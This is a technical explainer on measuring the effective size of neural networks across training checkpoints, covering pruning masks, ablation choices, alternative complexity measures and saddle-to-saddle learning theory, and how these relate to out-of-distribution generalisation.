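# Effective model size during training and the emergence of out-of-distribution generalisation

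## What it means for a network to use part of itself

The effective size of a neural network is, roughly, the size of the smallest part of it that behaves like the whole on a chosen set of inputs. Trained networks often have more parts than a given task needs, so their effective size can be far below their actual size, and it can change during training. Two networks may give the same answers even though one has memorised its training examples and the other has learned a rule that also covers cases outside the training data. If these solutions take up different amounts of a network, effective size might help to tell them apart. In the evidence so far, effective size falls when small networks learn a rule about strings of bits, but rises when language models learn not to rely on superficial cues in pairs of sentences.

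### Components that add up

A neural network takes in numbers and puts out numbers. An image enters as brightness values and a text as codes for words, and the output is usually a score for each possible answer. The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the total, often one that turns negative totals into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. Training changes the weights but not the connections between neurons. A model's parameter count, such as seven billion, includes the weights and a much smaller number of other adjustable values.

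Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token. Each of its many layers has several attention heads side by side, followed by one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. An attention head moves information from one token to another. For example, it might carry the subject of a sentence to the position of the verb. An MLP layer is a block of ordinary neurons that processes each token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes attention as mainly routing and combining information across the text, and MLP layers as often transforming it or retrieving facts.

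Each component adds its output to a running total, which the literature calls the residual stream, and every later component reads from that total. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vector for a token after the last of $L$ layers is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector the token started with, $a_k$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP. The term $a_k$ is itself a sum, with one term for each head. The usual description hides this, since it joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by a single large matrix. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles on how transformers compute, splits that matrix into one block per head and shows that the two descriptions are equivalent.

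Researchers ablate a head by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. The network adds its components' outputs together, so later components still receive a vector of the right length and the network still produces an answer, though it may be a worse one. The later components' own outputs may also change, because they compute them from a sum that lacks the head's usual output.

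*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) reports that deleting any single layer from a 15-layer VGG-type image classifier, where each layer feeds only the next, reduced its performance to chance. Residual networks, which add each layer's output to a running total, kept working. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeats the test on transformers and reports that only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer made text prediction almost imperceptibly worse. Effective size depends on how many layers can be removed at once, which deleting them one at a time does not show.

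Here, a component is the unit an experimenter chooses to count, such as a single weight, a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. A subnetwork is the network with some components removed and the remaining weights unchanged. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) counts neurons, while *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) counts attention heads and MLP layers, so their subnetwork sizes are not directly comparable. Many papers also discuss circuits, which Barez and colleagues define as sets of components together with the connections along which information flows between them. A subnetwork is a cruder description because it specifies only which components remain.

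### Size on paper and size in use

Suppose a network has ten neurons in a single layer, each with four incoming weights and one outgoing weight, for fifty weights in all. It answers "yes" if the neurons' weighted outputs add up to more than zero. Three of the neurons determine its answers on the test inputs. Four others have outgoing weights of zero, so nothing they compute affects the total. Two more compute the same value and have opposite outgoing weights, so they cancel. The last one shifts the total too little to change any of these answers. An experimenter can delete these seven neurons without changing the network's answers on the test inputs, and the fifteen weights of the remaining three reproduce the behaviour of all fifty.

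The parameter count is fifty whatever the network has learned, so we can't learn any of this from it. Testing neurons one at a time would also miss some of it. Deleting only one neuron of the cancelling pair leaves the other unbalanced and may change the answers, so each can look necessary even though the network works well without both. The tenth neuron was idle on the inputs the experimenter tried, but it could decide the answer on an input where the total is very close to zero. We therefore have to specify the inputs when we describe how much of a network is in use.

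Real networks have spare capacity of the same kind. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) found in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* that they could remove a large percentage of a trained transformer's attention heads without much loss in performance, and could cut some layers down to a single head. A network's design also doesn't determine how much of it will be used. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) examines forty small two-layer transformers that differ in the length of the lists they sort, their vocabulary and their random initialisation. When the second attention layer was ablated, 23 of them still got at least 90% of the items right, while accuracy in the other 17 fell below 90%.

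In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) studied the Qwen-2.5 family, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and mostly found no tendency for larger models, or models working on harder problems, to use a greater share of their layers. They estimated the depth at which layers stop composing new features and begin to refine existing ones. On a test of everyday language understanding, one measure put this point 61% of the way through a 28-layer model and 69% of the way through a 64-layer one. Another put it at 86% and 97%, so the estimate depends heavily on the measure. Effective depth also differs from effective size, since a layer that only refines an answer may still be needed to get it right.

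### Training runs, checkpoints and seeds

At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, a formula measures how wrong its outputs are, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this error. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one step. It is a complete, working network, so an experimenter can delete components from it to estimate its effective size, as they would with the fully trained network. Repeating this for a series of checkpoints gives a curve of effective size over the course of training.

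Two training runs with the same setup rarely produce the same network, because training usually begins from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studies language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Every run lasts 143,000 steps and leaves 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and then one every thousand steps. These checkpoints could miss a rise and fall in effective size that took only a few hundred steps late in a run. A curve from one seed is also weak evidence, because that run may be atypical. Most of the fifty runs behaved much alike, but two of the ten at the largest size had sudden spikes in training error and ended as outliers.

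Many experiments on language models start from a model that someone else has already trained on general text and train it further on one narrower task. This further training is called fine-tuning.

### Three tests

The easiest test of a network uses its training data, and the network can pass by memorising. An in-distribution (ID) test is stricter and uses held-out data, which are examples from the same source that the experimenter kept out of training. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from a source that differs from the training data in some stated way, such as longer lists or unusual sentence structures.

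A network can do well on held-out data and still fail on data from a different source. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The network might learn to separate cats from dogs, or it might learn a rule that also swaps the two labels whenever that pixel is not red. Both rules fit every training photograph and agree on every held-out photograph from the same source, where the pixel is also red. But they give opposite answers when the pixel is yellow, so no amount of in-distribution testing could show which rule the network had learned.

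Something similar to the swapped-label example happens with ordinary data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT a hundred times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to judge whether the first sentence implies the second. Every run started from BERT's own weights, and the runs differed only in the random initial weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that require attention to grammar. In one group of pairs, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on this group ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing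 would give about 50%.

A network that guessed would score about fifty percent, so one that scores zero must be following some rule. The rule is probably that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. This is a heuristic, meaning a shallow rule that works on the training distribution but fails outside it. HANS covers thirty kinds of sentence pair, and results vary considerably among the harder ones, so a network that passes one OOD test may still fail another.

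Grokking is a jump in accuracy on held-out data long after the network has fitted its training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term, and recent papers such as *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) still use it in that sense. The held-out examples in *Grokking* were chosen at random from the same tables of equations as the training data, so the term originally described success on an in-distribution (ID) test.

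### Two opposed expectations

There is a good argument that effective size should fall when a network begins to generalise. A network that memorises needs larger weights as the number of training examples grows, whereas a general rule already covers the new examples. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) reason this way in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, and conclude that with enough training data the rule must need smaller weights than memorisation. Training often includes weight decay, which steadily pushes weights towards zero and so should favour the rule. Merrill and colleagues describe the change as a competition in which a sparse subnetwork that generalises well replaces a dense one that generalises poorly.

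This argument has a gap, because Varma and colleagues measure efficiency by how large the weights must be to produce an answer of a given confidence, and a solution with small weights could still use many components. A similar caution applies to Aaronson and colleagues' case for simple rules. They prove that a rule that depends on few features of the input will generalise to new data, given enough training examples and provided that the features that matter, and those the rule uses, have the same distribution as in training. But they count features of the input, and even a rule about a single feature may take many neurons to compute.

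If the network has learned a heuristic instead of memorising, its effective size should rise as it generalises. A heuristic can be very small. To judge sentence pairs by shared words, a network needs little more than a few attention heads that match repeated words. To get the doctor and lawyer example right, it must also work out who visited whom, and it may well do so by building on the word-matching it already has. The general rule would then consist of the heuristic plus further machinery, and so use more of the network. Bhaskar and colleagues argue for this account in fine-tuned language models, and call the shared set of simple heads the heuristic core.

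Both expectations can hold, for different kinds of task, because the first compares the general rule with a bulky store of cases and the second compares it with a compact heuristic. They also differ on which components the network uses, which gives a second way to test them. If a sparse subnetwork replaces a dense one, the two should share few components, and deleting the dense one after the change should do little harm. If the general rule depends on the heuristic, the heuristic's components should still be in use at the end of training, and deleting them should damage the general rule as well.

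## How effective size is measured and what can go wrong

To test these expectations, an experimenter needs a number for each checkpoint, and so an exact definition. Number a network's components from 1 to $n$. A mask $m$ has a 1 for every component to keep and a 0 for every component to remove. Write $f$ for the full network, $f_m$ for the subnetwork that the mask leaves, and $A(f, D)$ for the score of $f$ on a dataset $D$. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the effective size is

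$$S_\varepsilon(f, D) = \min_m \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \;:\; |A(f_m, D) - A(f, D)| \le \varepsilon \right\}$$

Effective size is the number of components in the smallest subnetwork whose score on $D$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the full network's. Bhaskar and colleagues use accuracy as the score and set $\varepsilon$ to three percentage points. Because the criterion uses the absolute difference between the scores, a subnetwork that scores more than $\varepsilon$ above the full network also fails to be faithful.

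Two networks can be equally accurate and still give different answers. If each is 84% accurate and their mistakes fall on different examples, they disagree on 32% of the examples. A stricter version of the definition replaces accuracy with the share of inputs on which $f_m$ and $f$ give the same answer.

The minimum is hard to find. The BERT model that Bhaskar and colleagues study has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP layer. That makes 156 components and about $9 \times 10^{46}$ possible masks, too many to try. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, describe a second obstacle. Training follows the slope of an error measure, but a count of components has no slope to follow, since it stays flat and then jumps by one. They replace each yes-or-no decision with a random quantity whose average varies smoothly.

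### Learning which components to keep

Bhaskar and colleagues use this method to find subnetworks in a fine-tuned model. They first freeze all the weights so that only the mask can change. Louizos and colleagues train the weights and the mask together, which is sensible if the aim is a small network that works. But further training could move the weights to a new solution, and the size of the resulting network would then be weak evidence about the original one.

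Next, each head and each MLP layer gets a gate $z$ between 0 and 1. With the gate at 1, the component passes on its own output. With the gate at 0, later layers receive the component's average output over the training data instead. Each gate has one adjustable number, $\alpha$, which sets how far it tends to be open. At every step the computer draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and calculates

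$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log \alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad \bar{s} = s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the values cluster near the two ends. The second formula stretches the range to run from $\gamma = -0.1$ to $\zeta = 1.1$. The third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so a gate can be completely shut or completely open. $z$ then follows the hard concrete distribution. If $\log \alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, about 23% of draws give exactly 0, another 23% give exactly 1, and the rest fall in between. Raising $\alpha$ moves the draws towards 1. The randomness is useful because a gate fixed at 0 would give training no slope to follow, whereas the average over many draws changes smoothly with $\alpha$.

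The gates then need something to optimise. Bhaskar and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the full model gives answer $y$ the probability $p(y)$ and the gated model gives it $q(y)$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

This formula doesn't use the correct labels, so the gates are trained to reproduce the full model's outputs, including its mistakes. Suppose the full model gives "implies" a probability of 0.9 and the gated model gives it 0.6. Both would output "implies", so accuracy is the same, but the divergence is about 0.23. The search therefore optimises for a closer match than the later accuracy test requires.

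Left to itself, this objective would keep almost every gate open, since the full model imitates itself perfectly. A further term pushes the sparsity towards a target:

$$\lambda_1 (r - t) + \lambda_2 (r - t)^2$$

where $r$ is the current sparsity and $t$ is the target. This is a Lagrangian term, meaning that its strength adjusts itself. The gates change so as to lower the total, while $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ change so as to raise it, and the pressure keeps building for as long as the sparsity misses its target. The target itself climbs gradually from zero. For a final sparsity of 50%, a run lasts 9,300 steps, and the target is still rising for the first 9,000.

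At the end, the experimenter switches off the randomness, which leaves each gate with a definite value, and rounds these values to 0 or 1 using a cut-off that need not be 0.5. Bhaskar and colleagues chose the cut-off, in steps of 0.05, that brought the sparsity closest to the target. This was 0.5 for a target sparsity of 50% and 0.35 for 70%.

Each search yields one subnetwork at one sparsity. To get a checkpoint's effective size, they repeat the search at sparsities in multiples of 5%, average the accuracy on $D$ over three seeds, and take the highest sparsity at which the average is within three points of the full model. One search takes about ninety minutes on a single graphics processor, so three seeds at each of nineteen sparsities would take around 85 hours per checkpoint. Their fine-tuning run on MNLI saved about 120 checkpoints, one every 500 steps. Pruning them all in full would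 take over 10,000 hours, and the whole project used only about 750, so curves made this way can have only a few points.

### Removing the smallest neurons first

Merrill and colleagues use a procedure that needs less computation, for a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. They rank the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and delete them in order, starting with the lowest-ranked. If $f_k$ is the network with only the $k$ highest-ranked neurons left, the effective size is the smallest $k$ for which $f_k(x) = f(x)$ on every input $x$ in a chosen set. There are only about a thousand subnetworks to try, and the procedure needs no gates, pruning seed or tolerance.

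Because the answers must be identical on every input, a single input can change the effective size greatly. If 20 neurons reproduce the full network's answers on 99 inputs out of 100, but matching the last one takes 400 because its score is close to the borderline, the effective size is 400. The ranking can also be misleading because it leaves out outgoing weights. The ten-neuron network described earlier had four neurons whose outgoing weights were zero. If their incoming weights were large, they would rank first, and the procedure could not return fewer than seven neurons, even though three are enough.

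The magnitude ranking counts neurons and the learned mask counts heads and layers, so whether each count rises or falls during training is more informative than its value.

### One checkpoint, several sizes

Even one procedure gives several effective sizes for the same checkpoint. The following invented figures are for a network with 100 components that an experimenter has pruned to a range of sparsities.

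| Sparsity | Components left | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 84% | 70% |
| 10% | 90 | 84% | 69% |
| 20% | 80 | 84% | 68% |
| 30% | 70 | 83% | 66% |
| 40% | 60 | 83% | 58% |
| 50% | 50 | 82% | 41% |
| 60% | 40 | 80% | 22% |
| 70% | 30 | 76% | 8% |
| 80% | 20 | 61% | 5% |

An effective size can be interpreted only if its dataset and tolerance are known. With a tolerance of three points, a subnetwork must score at least 81% on the ID data, and the smallest that does so has 50 components. On the OOD data, it must score at least 67%, which takes 80 components. The ID and OOD sizes are 60 and 90 with a tolerance of one point, and 40 and 70 with a tolerance of five. On an equal mixture of the two datasets, the full network scores 77%, and the effective size with a tolerance of three points is 70.

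Suppose an earlier checkpoint of the same network follows a heuristic and scores 84% on the ID data but only 5% on the OOD data. Any subnetwork that still follows the heuristic will also score about 5% on the OOD data, so it counts as faithful there. The OOD effective size at this checkpoint might be 20 or 30, which is the size of the heuristic. If it later rose to 80, the two numbers would measure different behaviours. An experimenter wants to know about that difference, but it would be wrong to read the first number as the size of an early solution to the OOD problem.

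In 2019, before the term was used this way, Michel and colleagues drew pruning curves at successive points in training. Their model translated German to English and had six layers with eight heads each. They scored each head's importance as the average size of the change in the model's error when the head's mask value changes slightly. At every epoch (a full pass through the training data), they removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. They measured translation quality by BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations.

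In the first two epochs, the score fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, so most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch onwards, Michel and colleagues could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the score. If we accept that loss, the model was using about 60% of its heads from the tenth epoch to the fortieth, the last they show. By this measure, effective size fell early in training, but they did not compare these curves with any measure of OOD generalisation, so the fall could have accompanied ordinary learning of the task.

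### Counts that need no mask search

Several other quantities go by names such as "effective number" or "effective dimension", and most are cheaper to compute. The simplest works on a list of importance scores. Divide each score by the total, so that the shares $p_i$ add up to one, and calculate

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

This is the inverse Simpson index, which ecologists use to measure species diversity. If ten components have equal shares, it equals ten. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the squares add up to 0.52 and the index is about 1.9. In *Effective Model Pruning*, Wang, Guralnik and colleagues (2025) turn it into a pruning rule by rounding $N_{\text{eff}}$ down and keeping that many of the highest-scoring components (one in this example). On four image classifiers, the rule removed between 43% and 62% of the components, and the error measure was slightly lower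 afterwards. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of components they kept, performance began to suffer at about the point where they kept fewer than $N_{\text{eff}}$.

However, the index measures only how unevenly the scores are spread, not how the network behaves. If a large network's weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, as in many untrained networks, and their magnitudes are used as scores, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the number of weights. Under the rule, about 36% of the weights would count as dispensable before the network had learned anything. Only a test of the pruned network can show whether a change in $N_{\text{eff}}$ during training reflects a change in effective size.

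Spectral effective dimension counts directions instead of components. Its formula is

$$d(\mu) = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \mu}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes, for example, how the data spread out in the network's internal representation. Each eigenvalue gives the amount of variation along one direction. A direction with $\lambda_i$ far above the chosen level $\mu$ adds nearly one to the sum, and a direction far below it adds nearly nothing. Eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.01 with $\mu = 0.1$ give about 2. A single direction can involve every neuron in a layer, so a network may have a low effective dimension and still stop working if an experimenter deletes any part of it.

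Effective degrees of freedom measure how closely a fitted model follows its training labels. For methods in which the fitted values are a fixed matrix times the observed values, $\hat{y} = Sy$, the number is the trace of $S$, the sum of its diagonal entries. A model that predicts the overall average for everyone has a trace of 1, and one that reproduces each of $n$ observations exactly has a trace of $n$. In ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, the trace is equal to the spectral formula above. A neural network has no such fixed matrix. The usual generalisation adds up how much each fitted value would move if its own observation had a different expected value:

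$$\mathrm{GDF} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}(\hat{y}_i)}{\partial \mu_i}$$

with $\mu_i$ now standing for the expected value of observation $i$. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, adapt this to yes-or-no labels by flipping a few labels at a time, fitting the network again and recording how its predictions move. With 200 examples, ten flips at a time and a hundred repetitions, that means fitting the network 2,000 times, which is feasible for their networks of at most ten hidden neurons. They compare the result with a second estimate, the gap between the log-likelihood of the data under the fitted model and its log-likelihood under cross-validation, where each example is left out of the fit that predicts it. The two agreed only when the model described the data adequately.

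Degrees of freedom should fall when a network stops memorising and starts to follow a rule, because a rule depends little on any single label. A heuristic also depends little on any single label, so the measure may not change when the network moves from a heuristic to a better rule.

The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, describes how the error measure, or loss, behaves around a trained network. The nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the trained network's form a region whose volume shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, leaving out a possible logarithmic factor. If the loss rises as $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region is a disc with area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If it rises as $w_1^2$ while $w_2$ can vary freely within some range, the area is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$. In simple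 cases like these, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights that affect the loss, and a weight counts for less if the loss rises more slowly than its square. The coefficient describes small changes to the weights, whereas pruning sets whole components to zero or to an average, which is often a large change. Other researchers measure how far they can compress a description of the weights.

In *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise*, Arora, Irto and colleagues (2023) repeatedly remove the smallest 20% of a network's weights and retrain it, then count the weights in whichever pruned version has the lowest test error. Their networks classified handwritten digits, with some of the training labels deliberately scrambled, and started with between 45,200 and 8.8 million weights. The best pruned versions had between about 4,900 and 17,100. Because the starting size made so little difference,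 Arora and colleagues treat the count as a property of the task. The count cannot serve as the effective size of a checkpoint, because retraining changes the remaining weights and the pruned network is often better than the original.

### A mask can hold information of its own

The choice of mask depends on data, so some of what a subnetwork can do may come from the mask. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, work out what this means for networks that someone prunes down to a small fraction of their weights. They define an effective parameter count which, leaving out logarithmic factors, is

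$$p_{\text{eff}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i m_i\Big] + I(m; \mathcal{D})$$

The first term is the expected number of weights kept. The second is the mutual information between the mask and the training data $\mathcal{D}$, which is the number of bits of information that knowing one gives about the other. They then prove that a network that fits noisy data more closely than the noise level must respond sharply to small changes in its input, unless $p_{\text{eff}}$ is large. Trying every mask and keeping the best does not avoid the problem, because the comparison puts information about the data into the mask.

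Kumar and colleagues compare networks of equal sparsity and find that those whose masks came from training the full network could memorise more noisy examples than those whose masks were chosen before training. The theorem does not apply to large language models that see each example only once, because such models do not fit their data below the noise level. Kumar and colleagues suspect that something similar holds for them.

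How much this matters depends on what the mask removes. There are about $2^{152}$ ways to keep 78 of BERT's 156 heads and MLP layers, so the mask can hold at most about 152 bits. A mask that keeps half of 100 million individual weights can hold nearly 100 million bits. At 95% sparsity, a mask over individual weights can hold up to 5.7 bits per remaining weight. Counting whole heads therefore limits the problem, and fitting the mask on one part of the dataset and checking faithfulness on another can reduce it further.

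*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that pruning a sufficiently large transformer with random weights can approximate any given transformer. The random network has learned nothing, so in this extreme case the mask supplies all of the behaviour. Bhaskar and colleagues give this result as a reason for removing whole heads and layers instead of single weights. The theorem shows that a suitable mask exists in a larger network, but not how often a search on a trained network produces behaviour that the network lacked. An experimenter could check for this by running the same search on an untrained network of the same shape. If the search also finds a subnetwork there that matches the trained model, its result depends little on what the model learned.

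### Agreement on familiar inputs only

A subnetwork can match the full network on every input in $D$ and behave differently on other inputs. Friedman and colleagues (2024) document this for another kind of simplification in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, where they simplified the internal representations of transformers. In some cases, the simplified model performed as well as the original on in-distribution data but worse on tests of systematic generalisation, so someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

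Pruning has the same weakness. Bhaskar and colleagues pruned one BERT model to 50% sparsity with twelve different seeds, and all twelve subnetworks came within about three points of the full model on MNLI. But their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% on one kind of HANS sentence pair, in which the first sentence (such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran") does not imply the second ("The actor ran"). The full model scored 33.0% on these pairs, so some subnetworks did much worse and at least one did considerably better. So removing whole heads doesn't guarantee that a subnetwork behaves like the original.

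The remedy is to test faithfulness on the OOD data and to report ID and OOD effective sizes separately. Some experimenters also fit the mask on OOD examples to test whether the network contains a part that generalises, even if the whole network does not.

### Components that stand in for one another

If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Michel and colleagues provide indirect evidence that this is common. They removed each of the 96 encoder heads in a large translation model in turn, and only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, four of them by raising it. In BERT, they could cut any one layer to a single head without much loss. Doing this in every layer would remove 132 of the 144 heads, but performance dropped sharply once they had removed more than about 40% of the heads across the network. When only one layer was cut,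 heads in other layers may have compensated for the missing ones, though many losses too small to detect individually could also have added up.

A smaller example from Bhaskar and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Ablating three particular heads of their BERT model one at a time changed its MNLI accuracy by +0.1, +0.2 and −0.4 points, but ablating all three together lowered it by 2.9 points.

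Searching for whole subnetworks handles duplicate components better than ablating components one by one, because the search keeps one copy and drops the other. But the resulting count excludes the dropped copies, so it measures how many components would suffice, which may be well below the number that contribute to the full network's answers. The copy that is kept may also depend on the seed, so Bhaskar and colleagues record how often each head appears over twelve seeds. A head that appears every time probably has no substitute, whereas one that appears in half of the subnetworks may have a duplicate.

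### An upper bound that can move

If a search finds a faithful subnetwork with 50 components, the effective size is at most 50. It could be much lower, because searches using learned gates or magnitude ranking try only a tiny fraction of the possible masks. This error would matter little for comparing checkpoints if it were the same at each one, but a network may become harder to prune during training for reasons unrelated to how much of it is needed. The measured size would then rise even though the true size stayed the same.

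Learned gates are also sensitive to their training settings. Bhaskar and colleagues found that changing a learning rate by a factor of three could make the search unstable. When $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ adapted too slowly, sparsity stayed near zero until the target reached about 15%, then overshot the target, and the subnetwork lost much of its accuracy. Such a setting would make a network's effective size look larger than it is.

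Averaging over seeds can also inflate the measured effective size. Suppose the full network scores 84% and three searches at the same sparsity give subnetworks that score 82%, 78% and 77%. Their average is 79%, which fails a three-point test, but the first subnetwork passes, and the definition requires only one that does. Both results are worth reporting, because the average shows what a typical search achieves and the best result gives a tighter upper bound. Each checkpoint also needs the same number of seeds and steps, because a more thorough search at one of them would produce a dip in measured size. In a network of ten or twenty components, an experimenter can test every mask and find out how far the search was from the true minimum.

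### Choices that change the answer

Whether a component counts towards effective size can depend on how it is ablated. Suppose an attention head adds the same vector to the residual stream on every input. Later layers have adapted to this constant, so replacing the head's output with zeros may damage the network badly. Replacing it with its average changes nothing, because the average is that same vector. Michel and colleagues use zeros and would count this head, while Bhaskar and colleagues use averages and would not. In OOD tests, however, averages taken from the training data may not match a head's usual output on longer or more unusual inputs. A subnetwork might then fail partly because the averages don't suit those inputs.

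The tolerance matters most when accuracy declines gradually with sparsity, as in the OOD column of the table. Publishing the whole curve of accuracy against sparsity, as Michel and colleagues did, lets readers apply their own tolerance.

The unit of counting can even reverse the result. If an early checkpoint relies on 300 neurons in two layers and a later one relies on 60 neurons spread over six layers, the effective size falls to a fifth when counted in neurons but triples when counted in layers. Counting components of different sizes as equal can also mislead. An MLP layer in BERT has about 24 times as many weights as an attention head, yet each counts as one component in the sparsity that Bhaskar and colleagues report. Their searches could have removed MLP layers but never did, so all the variation in their effective sizes comes from attention heads. If fine-tuning changed how many neurons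 inside the MLP layers were needed, the change would not be visible in this count.

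## Theory: why effective size might grow or shrink during training

Exact results exist only for simple networks, and they show that the part of a network in use can either grow or shrink during training. When the initial weights are very small, units tend to come into use a few at a time, so the number in use grows. Weight decay and random noise can later reduce it.

### From saddle to saddle

The loss is like the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight, and training moves downhill. A saddle is a level point, like a mountain pass, from which the loss still falls in some directions. The slope near a saddle is slight, so the weights change slowly and the training error plateaus. Once the weights have moved far enough downhill, the error drops quickly, and the network may then approach another saddle. This pattern is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

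In a network with several layers, the point where every weight is zero is usually a saddle. Changing one weight there has no effect, because the other layers still multiply the result by zero. A network with tiny initial weights therefore starts close to a saddle.

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, study networks that only multiply their input by one matrix after another. Such a network is equivalent to a single matrix, $A = W_L \cdots W_1$, whose rank is the number of independent directions it passes on. They analyse gradient flow, which is training with infinitely small steps, in the limit where the initial weights shrink towards zero. They prove that the network leaves the saddle at zero along a path that a network with one neuron per hidden layer could also follow, and comes arbitrarily close to a saddle where $A$ has rank one. The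 proof assumes that the slope of the error at zero has a single strongest direction. The result holds with probability one for up to three weight matrices, but for more they could guarantee only a probability of at least one half, because they could not rule out that the network gets stuck.

That covers the first step. Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the network then visits saddles of rank two, three and so on until it fits the data. They could not prove this, partly because the network might approach the next saddle from an unfavourable direction. Their simulations agree with the conjecture. A network with four weight matrices and hidden layers of 100 neurons went through three plateaus when trained to reproduce a matrix of rank three.

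With large initial weights, by contrast, a wide network starts near a solution and far from any saddle, so it need not pass through low ranks. Jacot and colleagues trained networks on a fifth of the entries of a 30-by-30 matrix of rank one. When the initial weights were small, the error on the hidden entries came close to zero, but when they were large, the learned matrix had almost full rank and its error on those entries was no better than guessing zero everywhere. This result concerns ID generalisation, because the hidden entries belong to the same matrix as the visible ones.

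### Three modes, learned in order

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents a case that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved exactly. A linear map is a sum of modes. Each mode reads one direction of the input, multiplies it by a strength and writes the result along one direction of the output. Let $s$ be a mode's strength in the training data and $a$ its strength in a network with two layers of weights. Then $a = uv$, where $u$ and $v$ are the mode's coefficients in the two layers. Gradient flow on the squared error gives

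$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = v(s - uv), \qquad \tau \frac{dv}{dt} = u(s - uv)$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed. If $u$ and $v$ start equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s}{1 + \left(\frac{s}{a(0)} - 1\right) e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

The equations are exact if the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and if the initial weights already line up with the modes. Growth is slow while the mode is weak because of the factor $a$, and the factor $s - a$ slows it to a stop as $a$ approaches $s$. With a single layer, the factor $2a$ would be missing, so all modes would approach their final strengths at the same relative rate, without steps.

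For example, three modes with $s = 4$, 2 and 1, each starting at $a(0) = 0.01$ with $\tau = 1$, reach half their final strength at about $t = 0.75$, 1.32 and 2.30. The squared error on training-like data is the sum of $(s-a)^2$ over the modes, leaving out noise that no linear map can fit. If an OOD test uses only inputs that vary along the weakest mode's input direction, its error depends on that mode alone. The table gives each error as a percentage of its starting value.

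| Time | Mode with $s=4$ | Mode with $s=2$ | Mode with $s=1$ | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 82% | 97% |
| 1.0 | 3.53 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 17% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 3.99 | 1.34 | 0.17 | 5% | 71% |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 1.87 | 0.36 | 2% | 42% |
| 2.5 | 4.00 | 1.98 | 0.60 | 0.8% | 16% |
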